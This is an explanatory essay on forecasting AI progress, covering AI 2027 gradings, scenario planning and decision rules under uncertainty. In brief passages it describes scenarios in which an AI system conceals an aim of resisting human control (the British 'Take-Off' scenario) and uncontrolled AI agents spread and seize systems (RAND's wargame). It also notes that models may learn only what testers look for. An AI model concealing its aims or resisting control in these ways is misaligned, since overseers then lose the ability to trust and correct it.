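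The biggest revision came in November, after METR spent eleven weeks examining how AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). On this measure, events were five months *ahead* of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher, good enough for a company to replace its whole human research staff, in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029.

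This is a large change in three months, and it partly reflects how hard the speed-up from AI is to measure. In August, the group thought this was one of the measures on which reality lagged furthest behind the story. Even in its most aggressive forecast, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. At the low end of that range, the speed-up due to AI would be only 1.2 by the same calculation.

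Outsiders can check very little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) was not surprised by the result, but grants that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. For now, the safest reading is that *AI 2027* has been roughly right about the direction of AI progress but wrong about its speed, by an amount that depends on the measure used.

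### What an accurate opening can show

The two endings of *AI 2027* start from roughly the same premises, and everything the gradings have checked so far is common to both. Revenue figures and benchmark scores from 2025 therefore can't raise the probability of human extinction relative to that of the ending in which people keep control. The story is famous for its details about the goals of superintelligent machines, but the details that have come true are mostly about business and engineering.

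A correct prediction supports a view only to the extent that the event was less likely on rival views. Suppose a reader gives equal odds to two views, that AI will seize control and that it will remain a useful tool. If strong revenue growth had a 60 per cent chance on the first view and a 50 per cent chance on the second, seeing that growth would raise her confidence in the first view from 50 to only 55 per cent. If the chances were instead 40 and 2 per cent, her confidence would rise to 95 per cent.

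Early benchmark results distinguish a little between people who expect human-level machines soon and those who expect them later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that those who expected such machines before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But Epoch adds that two people can agree on the scores and still disagree about when the machines will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a weaker measure of real ability. It gives Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example, and a year of accurate benchmark forecasts would do little to settle their disagreement.

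The group's grading method makes this harder to see. The group writes a detailed path, later checks whether events are "roughly on track", and then estimates how fast they are moving along it. A single pace is a useful summary if the path is right, but it treats most errors as delays. If AI companies earn as much as the story predicted but their systems never develop goals of their own, the pace on revenue will still be close to 1. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the grading pointed out that nobody can yet score the story's claims about alignment, meaning whether a model has the aims its makers intended. A test score shows that a model can fix software, but good behavior doesn't show whether a model is honest or has only learned what its testers look for.

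Critics who make competing predictions provide better tests. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Lifland's group expects close to the opposite. The two sides could still disagree about what counts as "meaningfully", since METR's figures already describe AI that speeds up its own development under human direction. But if a company dismisses its human researchers and its progress gets faster, the sceptical prediction will have been wrong.

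### Stories that change what they describe

A published forecast can change how the people it describes behave. Moore's law is the standard example. Gordon Moore described a trend in 1965, and chipmakers came to treat it as a timetable. A firm that expected its rivals to double the number of transistors on schedule had to do the same or lose its customers, and its equipment suppliers planned for the same dates. This may partly explain why the industry kept adding researchers as the task became harder. Chips would surely have improved without the law, but perhaps less regularly.

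Critics make a similar charge against *AI 2027*. Company leaders who read that a rival could automate research in 2027 may spend more to get there first, and officials who read that China is about to step up its AI effort may want to act before it does. The story did reach such people. Its website had almost a million visitors within weeks, and members of the team gave talks at OpenAI. Evidence that it changed what anyone built is much harder to find. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND list the general problem, under the heading "Reflexivity", among the limitations of current methods for forecasting AGI.

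Kokotajlo and his co-authors deny that they intended such an effect. They wrote that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures, and by November 2026 the group was openly calling for companies to pause or slow frontier development. These aims are compatible but in tension, because the forecast will be wrong if the warning succeeds.

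Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a disaster has a 40 per cent chance if nobody says anything, and a public forecast of probability *p* frightens people into lowering that chance to 0.4 − 0.3*p*. If a forecaster announces 40 per cent, the chance falls to 28 per cent, so her forecast is too high. A published forecast is accurate only if *p* = 0.4 − 0.3*p*, which makes *p* about 31 per cent.

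In a race, by contrast, a higher forecast makes the event more likely. Suppose the chance that companies automate research by some date is 0.1 + 0.8*p*, where *p* is the announced probability, because each company fears being last. Announcing 10 per cent then makes the chance 18 per cent, and announcing 90 per cent makes it 82 per cent. The forecaster who says 90 will look much more perceptive than the one who says 10, although both were describing the same industry and their forecasts caused part of the difference.

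Self-defeating forecasts are also hard to grade. If people are still in charge in 2030, believers can say the warnings worked and sceptics can say there was never any danger. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would from then on assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This removes the effect of a political slowdown from the forecasts, but if governments or companies do slow down substantially, nobody will be able to check the dates directly.

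## Scenario planning

In scenario planning, planners who distrust any single story that assigns dates to future events write several with different outcomes and prepare for all of them. They don't claim to know which future will come, but they expect an organisation that has already worked through a future to recognise it sooner and respond better if it arrives.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, used scenarios to think about nuclear war. No two nuclear powers had fought one, so he had no record to extrapolate from. Kahn and his co-author Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causes and decision points (cited in Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, *Polyscene*, 2026). The method became famous in business through the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack led the work.

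### What Shell's scenarios achieved

In 1972 Shell's planners prepared a set of scenarios for the company's managers, ranging from restricted supply by oil-producing states to continued growth with no crisis. Wack, who described the work in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, thought a restriction was a serious possibility because several producers had small populations and could not usefully spend much more money. They therefore had little reason to pump more oil whenever importers wanted it. In October 1973 war broke out between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. By then, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption of supply.

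The planners had not said that the crisis would come, although people sometimes retell this as a successful prediction. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the planners' scenarios dealt with producers' revenues and oil supply, not with war. A set of scenarios that includes both a crisis and the absence of one will contain something that resembles almost any outcome, so the planners deserve little credit for the resemblance alone.

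A more interesting claim is that the exercise changed what Shell's managers did. This is hard to establish from one company, because we can't observe what Shell would have done in 1973 without scenarios. There is also the same selection bias as with "What 2026 looks like", since business schools would have had little reason to teach the Shell case if the embargo had never happened.

### From a decision to a set of stories

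Scenario planning usually starts from a decision, which determines how far ahead the planners look and what they can ignore. Suppose a college has to decide by the autumn whether to construct a building that would double its accountancy course. The loan runs for ten years, so the planners look ten years ahead.

The planners list the forces that could change how many students apply, including how well AI systems keep accounts, whether the law still requires a human signature on an audit, the number of school-leavers, the fees at other colleges and the price of bricks. Then they rank the forces by importance and uncertainty. The number of 18-year-olds in ten years' time is important, but the planners know it fairly well because those children are already eight, so they use the same figure in every scenario. The price of bricks is uncertain but won't change the decision. That leaves AI and the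 signature law as the critical uncertainties.

Two extremes for each give four combinations, usually drawn as a two-by-two grid. The planners write a narrative for every cell, explaining how the world got there. This can expose gaps. If AI does the accounts but a person must sign them, for instance, somebody has to say who pays when a signed audit turns out to be wrong. Finally, they test their options. Say the doubled course needs 300 applicants a year to cover its costs and the present one needs 120:

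| Scenario | Applicants | Doubled course | Present course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, signature required | 400 | works | works |
| Weak AI, no signature | 340 | works | works |
| Strong AI, signature required | 180 | fails | works |
| Strong AI, no signature | 60 | fails | fails |

The table shows that the building is worthwhile only if AI stays weak, whatever happens to the law. Because the table contains no probabilities, it isn't enough for the college to decide whether to build. The planners may now look for an option that was not on their list, such as a building that would also suit a nursing course.

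Analysts judge each scenario by whether it is plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and whether it challenges what the organisation expects. "Plausible" here means only that the scenario could happen. The scenarios must also differ in structure, because variations on the expected future would test very little.

### Five futures for British policy

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) applies the procedure on a larger scale. The office, which advises the British government, published the scenarios in June so that any department could test its plans against them. For the first version, in 2023, the team worked with more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties. Taking two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The team discarded the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

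The 2026 version has six uncertainties, because the team separated job losses from adoption. People can use AI everywhere without losing their jobs to it. Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 are the extremes the team considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI well beyond that of 2026.

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
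|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power and good data, and organisations give AI limited access and autonomy. In Open Frontier, progress is just as slow, but freely downloadable models come close to the best commercial ones, and states and criminals use AI to run cyber campaigns that last for weeks. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but law, custom and scarce computing power keep people involved, and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies dominate the market, employers replace staff with AI, and only half of the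 displaced workers find new jobs. In Take-Off, automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and the leading system conceals its aim of resisting human control.

The Government Office for Science asks departments to consider, for each of the five scenarios, what would help or hinder a policy, who would gain or lose, and what officials should start, stop or change today. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can add their own.

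Suppose a department plans to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI, mostly for other office work, and to fund the scheme from income tax. In Slow Burn, a small scheme is enough, since AI displaces mainly junior staff in a few sectors. In Open Frontier, more people need retraining, but there are few well-paid new roles to train for. The plan does best in Augmented Growth, where firms are hiring people to supervise AI. In Transformation Economy, the number of applicants jumps just as income tax revenue falls. In Take-Off, most people can no longer contribute much through office work, so the courses don't lead to jobs. After working through these scenarios, an official might keep the scheme but add training for manual or in-person work, and look for funding that does not shrink when employment falls.

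Officials can also use the scenarios for backcasting, in which they describe the 2030 they would like and work back to the steps that would lead there. They can test a shock, for example by asking what would happen if today's largest technology companies fell well behind the frontier.

The health department has already adapted the scenarios. It assumed high capability, kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about them. Dropping the other two scenarios saves work, but they are the ones in which AI disappoints, and in which a hospital plan that relies on AI to make up for a shortage of doctors would be most likely to fail. The department's case study describes its method but does not name any decision that the exercise changed.

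### Room for an intelligence explosion

Take-Off has the feedback loop that most singularity stories require, but the world it describes for 2030 is fairly familiar. Economic growth reaches the level of the post-war boom, the rich spend more on luxuries, and people nominally approve decisions they no longer understand. Vinge would object that the six scales are part of the old model. "Labour displacement" makes sense as a measure while people work for wages, but after an intelligence explosion it might not measure anything important.

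The same difficulty appears in *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Its five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, each with two endings. The Centre began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. These questions allow 512 combinations. The team removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten narratives, and reworked these with the help of 20 experts.

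One of the discarded factors was a "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The team left it out of the nine because it thought the main effect would be a higher chance of misalignment. This seems a mistake for a set meant to help governments, because speed also determines what a government can do. A treaty that takes two years to negotiate would come too late for a take-off that lasts a month.

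The group also drew graphs for its scenarios, and one of them illustrates Vinge's limit. It plots AI's score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks from METR on which a strong reference solution scores 1. The group estimated the theoretical maximum at about 2, but in Takeoff a superintelligence exceeds it. The graph can show the score going off the scale, but not what the superintelligence has done.

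A set of scenarios can therefore include the events leading up to an intelligence explosion. A planner can use these events, including the race between countries and the pressure to skip safety checks, to find out which policies would fail before the explosion starts. The description of what follows is much weaker evidence, and neither group says how likely an intelligence explosion is.

### Acting inside a scenario

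RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises require participants to make decisions about a crisis, whereas officials who only read about one can agree that it would be serious without deciding anything. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from the spring of 2025. Participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

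In the first turn, an unknown attacker has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading through systems worldwide and taking over factories, but nobody knows the agents' goals.

The players' answers depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to act against a possible Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. A government can hardly do both. The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They thought the United States had neither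 a plan for identifying and shutting down infected systems nor the means to carry one out.

Players predictably called for better ways of identifying an attacker, because the scenario's designers had withheld the attacker's identity. The conflict between the two responses to China is more informative, since it would arise in any real attack of unknown origin. The players' choices may also differ from those of a real committee, because only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and analysts made up 11 of the 12 players in the third run.

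Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held a later, larger series of ten exercises with 119 participants, described in another *Infinite Potential* report. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Both series record what informed people wanted after thinking about a crisis for two hours. This is useful for writing contingency plans, but neither series tested whether players would handle a real crisis better than people who had not taken part.

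### Writing out a policy's success

Scenario planners normally write futures first, then test policies in them. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project instead starts with a policy and asks whoever proposes it to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer has to say what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting on their incentives. If nobody can write such a story, something is probably wrong with the proposal.

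Writing out a scenario can expose gaps in proposals such as "Beat China to AGI" or retraining schemes. If the United States wins by a year, the writer has to decide what the country does with its lead while China races to catch up. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth, and the slogan doesn't help with the choice. If the plan is retraining and AI can do all office work, the writer has to find other jobs for the displaced workers and explain why machines don't take those as well.

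The group says the method changed its plans. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. When it wrote this into the story, it noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology, and verification became one of its priorities in real life.

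The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* dates it to the week after the 250th birthday of the United States in July 2026. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that anything so strange would persuade politicians. But the detail lets critics challenge specific parts of the plan, for instance by asking whether limits on large computing clusters would still work if somebody published an algorithm that produced superhuman AI on modest hardware.

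Passing the test is only a minimum. The AI Futures Project compares it to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but which isn't enough to win the contract. It also warns that writers may become too confident in a future they have spelled out, as one would expect from Tversky and Kahneman's work. A commenter added that leaders don't reliably follow their countries' incentives, and that a televised insult might change American policy more than any calculation of national interest.

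Another weakness is that whoever proposes the policy also chooses the world in which it succeeds. Ordinary scenario planning can correct for this, for example by testing Plan A in Slow Burn, where AI progress stalls by itself. Two governments would then have accepted intrusive controls to delay something that was not about to happen. Plan A's supporters might still think the controls were a worthwhile precaution, but they would have to defend them on those terms.

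### Whether the method improves decisions

Departments' demand for the British scenarios does not show that officials make better decisions with them. Advocates say scenarios protect planners against tunnel vision and against anchoring, which means staying too close to the first assumption one meets. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed.

Some experiments support the use of scenarios. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is an improvement if their first ranges were too narrow, as people's usually are. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning made management students less sensitive to how a problem was worded. Tetlock's exercises were less encouraging, but the results are compatible, because imagining more futures can make a person less attached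 to one of them and also make each of the others seem too likely.

These experiments measure judgments that people make within an hour or so. Few studies measure whether organisations go on to make better decisions, because such studies would have to be large and slow. Suppose that half of all major plans succeed without scenarios and 60 per cent succeed with them, which would be a large benefit. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need to randomly assign nearly 400 organisations to each group and then wait years for the results. It is easier to compare companies that already use scenarios with companies that don't, but the users may do better because they are richer or better managed.

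A planner can reasonably use scenarios to find weaknesses in a plan, because she can then check whether each weakness is real. She has much less reason to believe a consultant who promises that scenario planning will raise her profits.

### A handful out of thousands

Six scales with five values each allow 5^6, or 15,625, combinations. The British set contains five of them, about 0.03 per cent. In a more extreme case from Convergence Analysis, a group that studies strategy for AI risk, Kilian and colleagues defined 14 factors whose values combine in 15,116,544 ways. They used an expert survey and a computer method to reduce these to four scenarios. This raises the question of why a plan that works in four or five scenarios should be expected to work in the future that actually occurs.

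Most plans depend on only a few of the factors, which is part of the answer. Suppose a policy's success depends only on capability and security, and it is enough to rate each as low (1 or 2), middle (3) or high (4 or 5). The British set then covers four of the nine combinations. That is far better than 0.03 per cent, but one of the missing five is important. Capability is high only in Take-Off, where security and cooperation are both at their lowest. A department therefore can't use the set to find out how its policy would do if machines became far more capable than people and remained under control. Nor could it tell whether a failure in Take-Off came from the machines' ability or from the arms race.

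Planners also reply that many combinations make no sense and can be skipped. This is true, but people disagree about which ones. The Centre for Future Generations discarded an arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic. Open Frontier describes something fairly close to that, a world split into American and Chinese blocs in which AI has not fully automated its own development. The Centre also dropped futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought them less relevant to policy, though not unlikely. A reader who does not know this could easily conclude that open models always lead to disaster.

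Abdelwahed and colleagues propose choosing scenarios explicitly for variety. The analyst names the outcomes that matter, and a program looks for one plausible chain of events leading to each combination of outcomes it can reach in a limited number of steps. The program doesn't rank scenarios by likelihood, so a familiar future has no advantage over a strange one. Their test case covers six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. An outcome can include wars between any of the 15 pairs of countries. With at most five events per story, the program found eight different outcomes involving wars between five of the pairs. Three of those pairs had fought by the start of 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other 12 pairs had.

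A random pick of five of the 15 pairs would have had a 66 in 3,003 chance, or about 2 per cent, of including all three. But random choice is a weak baseline, since Iran's relations with both of its future opponents were already hostile in 2021. Abdelwahed and colleagues also chose the six countries after the wars had happened, and they present the case as an illustration rather than an independent test.

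Varied scenarios help only with events that somebody has put into the model. In a second case, about shipping, the program correctly included an outcome in which container lines diverted from the Panama Canal, but it sent the ships around the tip of South America. When drought reduced traffic through the canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across Panama by train. The program could not have suggested this because its list of possible actions did not include railways.

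## Rules for choosing without probabilities

Once a planner has tested her options in several scenarios, she still has to choose one, and often each option does well in some futures and badly in others. If she had a probability for every future, she could average each option's results. Around 1950, statisticians and economists proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities, and these rules can give different answers even to a very small problem.

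Suppose a government is deciding how much to prepare for advances in AI, which could come slowly, fast or abruptly. Officials score each result from 0 to 100, on a scale where every extra point is worth the same:

| | Slow | Fast | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Full preparation | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Staged preparation | 85 | 75 | 30 |

Full preparation wastes money if progress is slow but prevents the worst outcome if it is abrupt. Staged preparation starts with cheap measures and adds more as AI improves. This works best if progress is fast, but if progress is abrupt, the later stages come too late. None of the rules below makes up for futures missing from the table.

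### Best case, worst case and average

A planner who cares only about the best case compares the highest score in each row (100, 60 and 85) and chooses no preparation. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) recommend this rule for people exposed to large upsides, such as those who work with intellectual property. The rule is hard to recommend to a government because here it leads to the only option that can score 0.

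Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, she compares the lowest scores (0, 50 and 30) and chooses full preparation. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, the mathematician Abraham Wald adapted this rule from John von Neumann's theory of games and cast nature as the opponent. A chess player is right to expect the most damaging reply because the opponent is trying to win, but AI progress is not an opponent trying to harm an unprepared government.

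Maximin also ignores any evidence that makes a future unlikely without ruling it out. If new research cut the chance of abrupt progress to one in a million, the lowest scores would not change and the planner would still choose full preparation. If the research ruled it out, she would compare 60, 50 and 75 and switch to staged preparation. The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar complaint in 1951, in a passage quoted by cemmap, a British research centre. He called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and wrote that it could lead people to act as if they knew nothing, however many relevant experiments they had done.

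The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in the same year, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. The planner picks a coefficient of optimism, α, between 0 and 1, and gives each option the value

α × best score + (1 − α) × worst score

No preparation is then worth 100α, full preparation 50 + 10α, and staged preparation 30 + 55α. Full preparation is best if α is below 0.44, staged preparation if α is between 0.44 and 0.67, and no preparation if α is higher. She has no basis in the table for choosing α. The rule also uses only the best and worst scores for each option, so staged preparation would be worth the same if it scored 31 under fast progress instead of 75.

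Equal weighting, also called Laplace's rule, uses all the scores. The averages are 53.3 for no preparation, 56.7 for full and 63.3 for staged, so she chooses staged preparation. But the answer depends on how she divides up the futures, as it did for the person who split her belief evenly between ruin and paradise. Suppose an official splits "abrupt" into two futures, one in which an American company leads and one in which a Chinese company does, and gives each the scores "abrupt" had. The averages become 40 for no preparation, 57.5 for full and 55 for staged, so the official chooses full preparation.

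A planner can also look for an option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for a search that stops at the first option to meet a person's standards. A planner who already has all the options can instead set a threshold and see which ones pass. If she wants at least 50 in every future, only full preparation qualifies. If she wants at least 70 in as many futures as possible, staged preparation does best, since it reaches 70 in two futures, while no preparation does so in one and full preparation in none. If she wants 90, no preparation is the only option that reaches it in any future. The choice therefore depends heavily on the threshold, but the threshold need not be arbitrary. If a score below 50 means that hospitals lose power for a month, the planner has a good reason to set it at 50.

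### Regret, and an option that nobody chooses

Regret is the gap between what an option yields in a given future and what the best option would have yielded there. The best scores in the three columns are 100, 75 and 60, so the regrets are:

| | Slow | Fast | Abrupt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Full preparation | 50 | 15 | 0 | 50 |
| Staged preparation | 15 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

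Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is staged preparation. Savage did not think this rule was too pessimistic. TU Delft's slides recommend it for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards, and note that RAND's policy analysts often use it.

Suppose somebody proposes a crash programme designed only for abrupt progress, which scores 0, 0 and 100. The best possible score in the last column rises from 60 to 100, so the regrets there become 100 for no preparation, 40 for full and 70 for staged. The largest regret is now 100 for no preparation, 50 for full, 70 for staged and 100 for the crash programme. Adding a programme that the planner rejects therefore makes her switch from staged to full preparation.

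Herman Chernoff raised this kind of objection in 1954. Minimax regret violates a condition that Gray, in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, calls "irrelevant alternatives", which says that adding or removing other options should not change the order of two options. Of the eight rules Gray covers, only minimax regret fails this condition. A defender could say that the crash programme shows how much there was to gain if progress was abrupt, but accepting this would let an official who wants full preparation get it by adding a hopeless proposal to the list.

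Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a rational rule should have and notes that none of the common rules has them all. His own version of minimax regret has all eight, but only for some decision problems.

### Acting as if there were probabilities

Many statisticians, usually called Bayesians, think the planner cannot get rid of probabilities by refusing to write them down. Savage (1972, first published in 1954) gave the best-known argument for this view in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He proved that if a person's choices satisfy a short list of conditions, she acts as if she had a probability for every event and chose the option with the highest expected score.

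One of Savage's conditions is that the planner can rank all her options consistently. Another is the sure-thing principle, under which a result that two options share in some future should not affect the choice between them. In the original table, no preparation and full preparation both score 60 if progress is fast. If both scored 0 there instead, their order should stay the same. A planner who uses maximin breaks this condition because she compares only the worst scores. She prefers full preparation in the original table, where its worst score is 50 against 0, but is indifferent after the change, when both worst scores are 0.

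Staged preparation beats full preparation by at least 15 points if progress is slow or fast, and loses by 30 if it is abrupt. Full preparation can therefore have the higher expected score only if abrupt progress has at least one chance in three. A Bayesian can also ask officials who chose full preparation by maximin whether they believe the chance is that high. If they think it is one in twenty, full preparation has the lower expected score by their own estimate.

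The usual reply is that Savage's conditions make probabilities consistent but do not make them any good. Three planners might give slow, fast and abrupt progress these probabilities:

| Probabilities (%) | No preparation | Full preparation | Staged preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 10 | **82** | 53 | 77.5 |
| 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | 53.3 | 56.7 | **63.3** |
| 20, 20, 60 | 32 | **58** | 50 |

All three planners are coherent, and each chooses a different option. If none of them has much evidence, coherence doesn't help a government decide which one to trust. Savage saw part of the difficulty when he complained that his theory had no way to distinguish the probabilities people feel sure of from those they feel unsure of.

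### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people do not want to satisfy Savage's conditions. He asked readers to imagine an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. He first asked whether they would rather win $100 if the next ball drawn is red or if it is black. He then asked whether they would rather win $100 if the ball is either red or yellow, or if it is either black or yellow.

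Ellsberg reported that most people prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. No probabilities can explain both answers, because if red is more likely than black, then "red or yellow" must be more likely than "black or yellow". The answers also violate the sure-thing principle, because a yellow ball loses both bets in the first choice and wins both in the second.

Maximin and the Hurwicz rule don't explain the pattern either, since every bet has the same best and worst payoffs. Minimax regret doesn't explain it either. Ellsberg thought people respond to ambiguity, by which he meant how scarce, unreliable or conflicting their information about the probabilities is. They know exactly a third of the balls are red, but the share of black balls could be anything from zero to two-thirds.

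He proposed a rule that combines a person's best guess with the worst expectation she considers reasonable:

value = *w* × best-guess expectation + (1 − *w*) × worst reasonable expectation

Here *w* is her confidence in the guess. If winning is worth 6 and losing 0, her best guess is that a third of the balls are each colour, and *w* is one quarter, the bets come out like this:

| Bet | Worst expectation | Best guess | Value |
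|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Red or yellow | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage objecting that the worst possibilities already count in the best guess, so this rule counts them twice. His cautious chooser replies that she would back her best guess when betting pennies, but not when the stakes are high and she knows how little evidence supports it. Ellsberg saw no obvious reason why she would do worse than a Bayesian in the long run.

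Ellsberg had collected these answers informally, but some of the people who stuck to them after reflection had been committed to Savage's conditions, including Savage himself. In a later experiment with a similar urn, reported in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon, so the pattern may be less common than Ellsberg supposed. That would not show that the people who choose this way are irrational.

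The rule has a drawback for decisions about new technology. Ellsberg pointed out that it favours familiar policies over innovations, because people usually feel they know the risks of what they already do. He added that this confidence may be self-deceptive if they have overlooked some treacherous possibility.

### A range instead of a number

A person who can't name one probability may still be able to give a range. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, worked out a general theory of choosing with a set *C* of probability distributions. The value of an option *f* is

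J(*f*) = the minimum, over every distribution *P* in *C*, of the expected utility of *f* under *P*

The chooser calculates each option's expected score under whichever distribution in the set is worst for that option, and picks the option with the highest result. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If the set contains every possible distribution, the rule is maximin, because for each option some distribution makes the worst future certain.

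Say officials put the chance of abrupt progress at between 10 and 40 per cent and divide the rest equally between slow and fast. The expected score of no preparation falls from 72 to 48 across that range, and that of staged preparation falls from 75 to 60. The score of full preparation rises from 55.5 to 57. The lowest values are 48, 60 and 55.5, so they choose staged preparation. If they extend the range to 60 per cent, the lowest value for staged preparation drops to 50, so they choose full preparation.

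Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, derived their rule from conditions on a person's preferences, but they weakened one of the standard conditions. Their version requires a person who prefers one option to another to keep that preference after mixing both with the same *certain* result. The preference may change if the added result is uncertain, because that result might offset the ambiguity of one option and not the other.

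*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it "objectively rational" to choose one option over another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its minimum expected utility is at least as high. With a range of 10 to 40 per cent, staged preparation beats full preparation at every point, so officials who accept the range have no reason to argue about the two. If they extend the range to 60 per cent, staged preparation is better up to about 45 per cent and full preparation is better above that. Choosing full preparation then depends on their caution as well as the evidence.

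### Searching outwards from a first guess

Officials may not know how wide the range should be. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for this situation. It starts from a best estimate and a result that would be good enough. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends choosing the option that gives such a result under the widest set of circumstances, a rule it calls robust satisficing.

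Let *û* be the best estimate of an uncertain quantity, and let U(*α*, *û*) be a range around it that widens as *α* grows. If *r** is the lowest acceptable result and *r*(*x*, *u*) is what option *x* yields when the true value is *u*, then

robustness of *x* = the largest *α* for which *r*(*x*, *u*) ≥ *r** at every *u* in U(*α*, *û*)

Suppose the best estimate for abrupt progress is 10 per cent, slow and fast progress again share the rest, and officials want an expected score of at least 60. Without preparation, they meet that target until the chance of abrupt progress passes 25 per cent, so the estimate can be 15 percentage points too low. With staged preparation, they meet it up to 40 per cent, a margin of 30 points. Full preparation misses the target even if the estimate is right. But if officials will accept 55, full preparation meets the target at every probability, while staged preparation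 fails above 50 per cent. A lower target allows for a larger error in the estimate, and officials can see how much robustness they would give up by aiming for a higher score.

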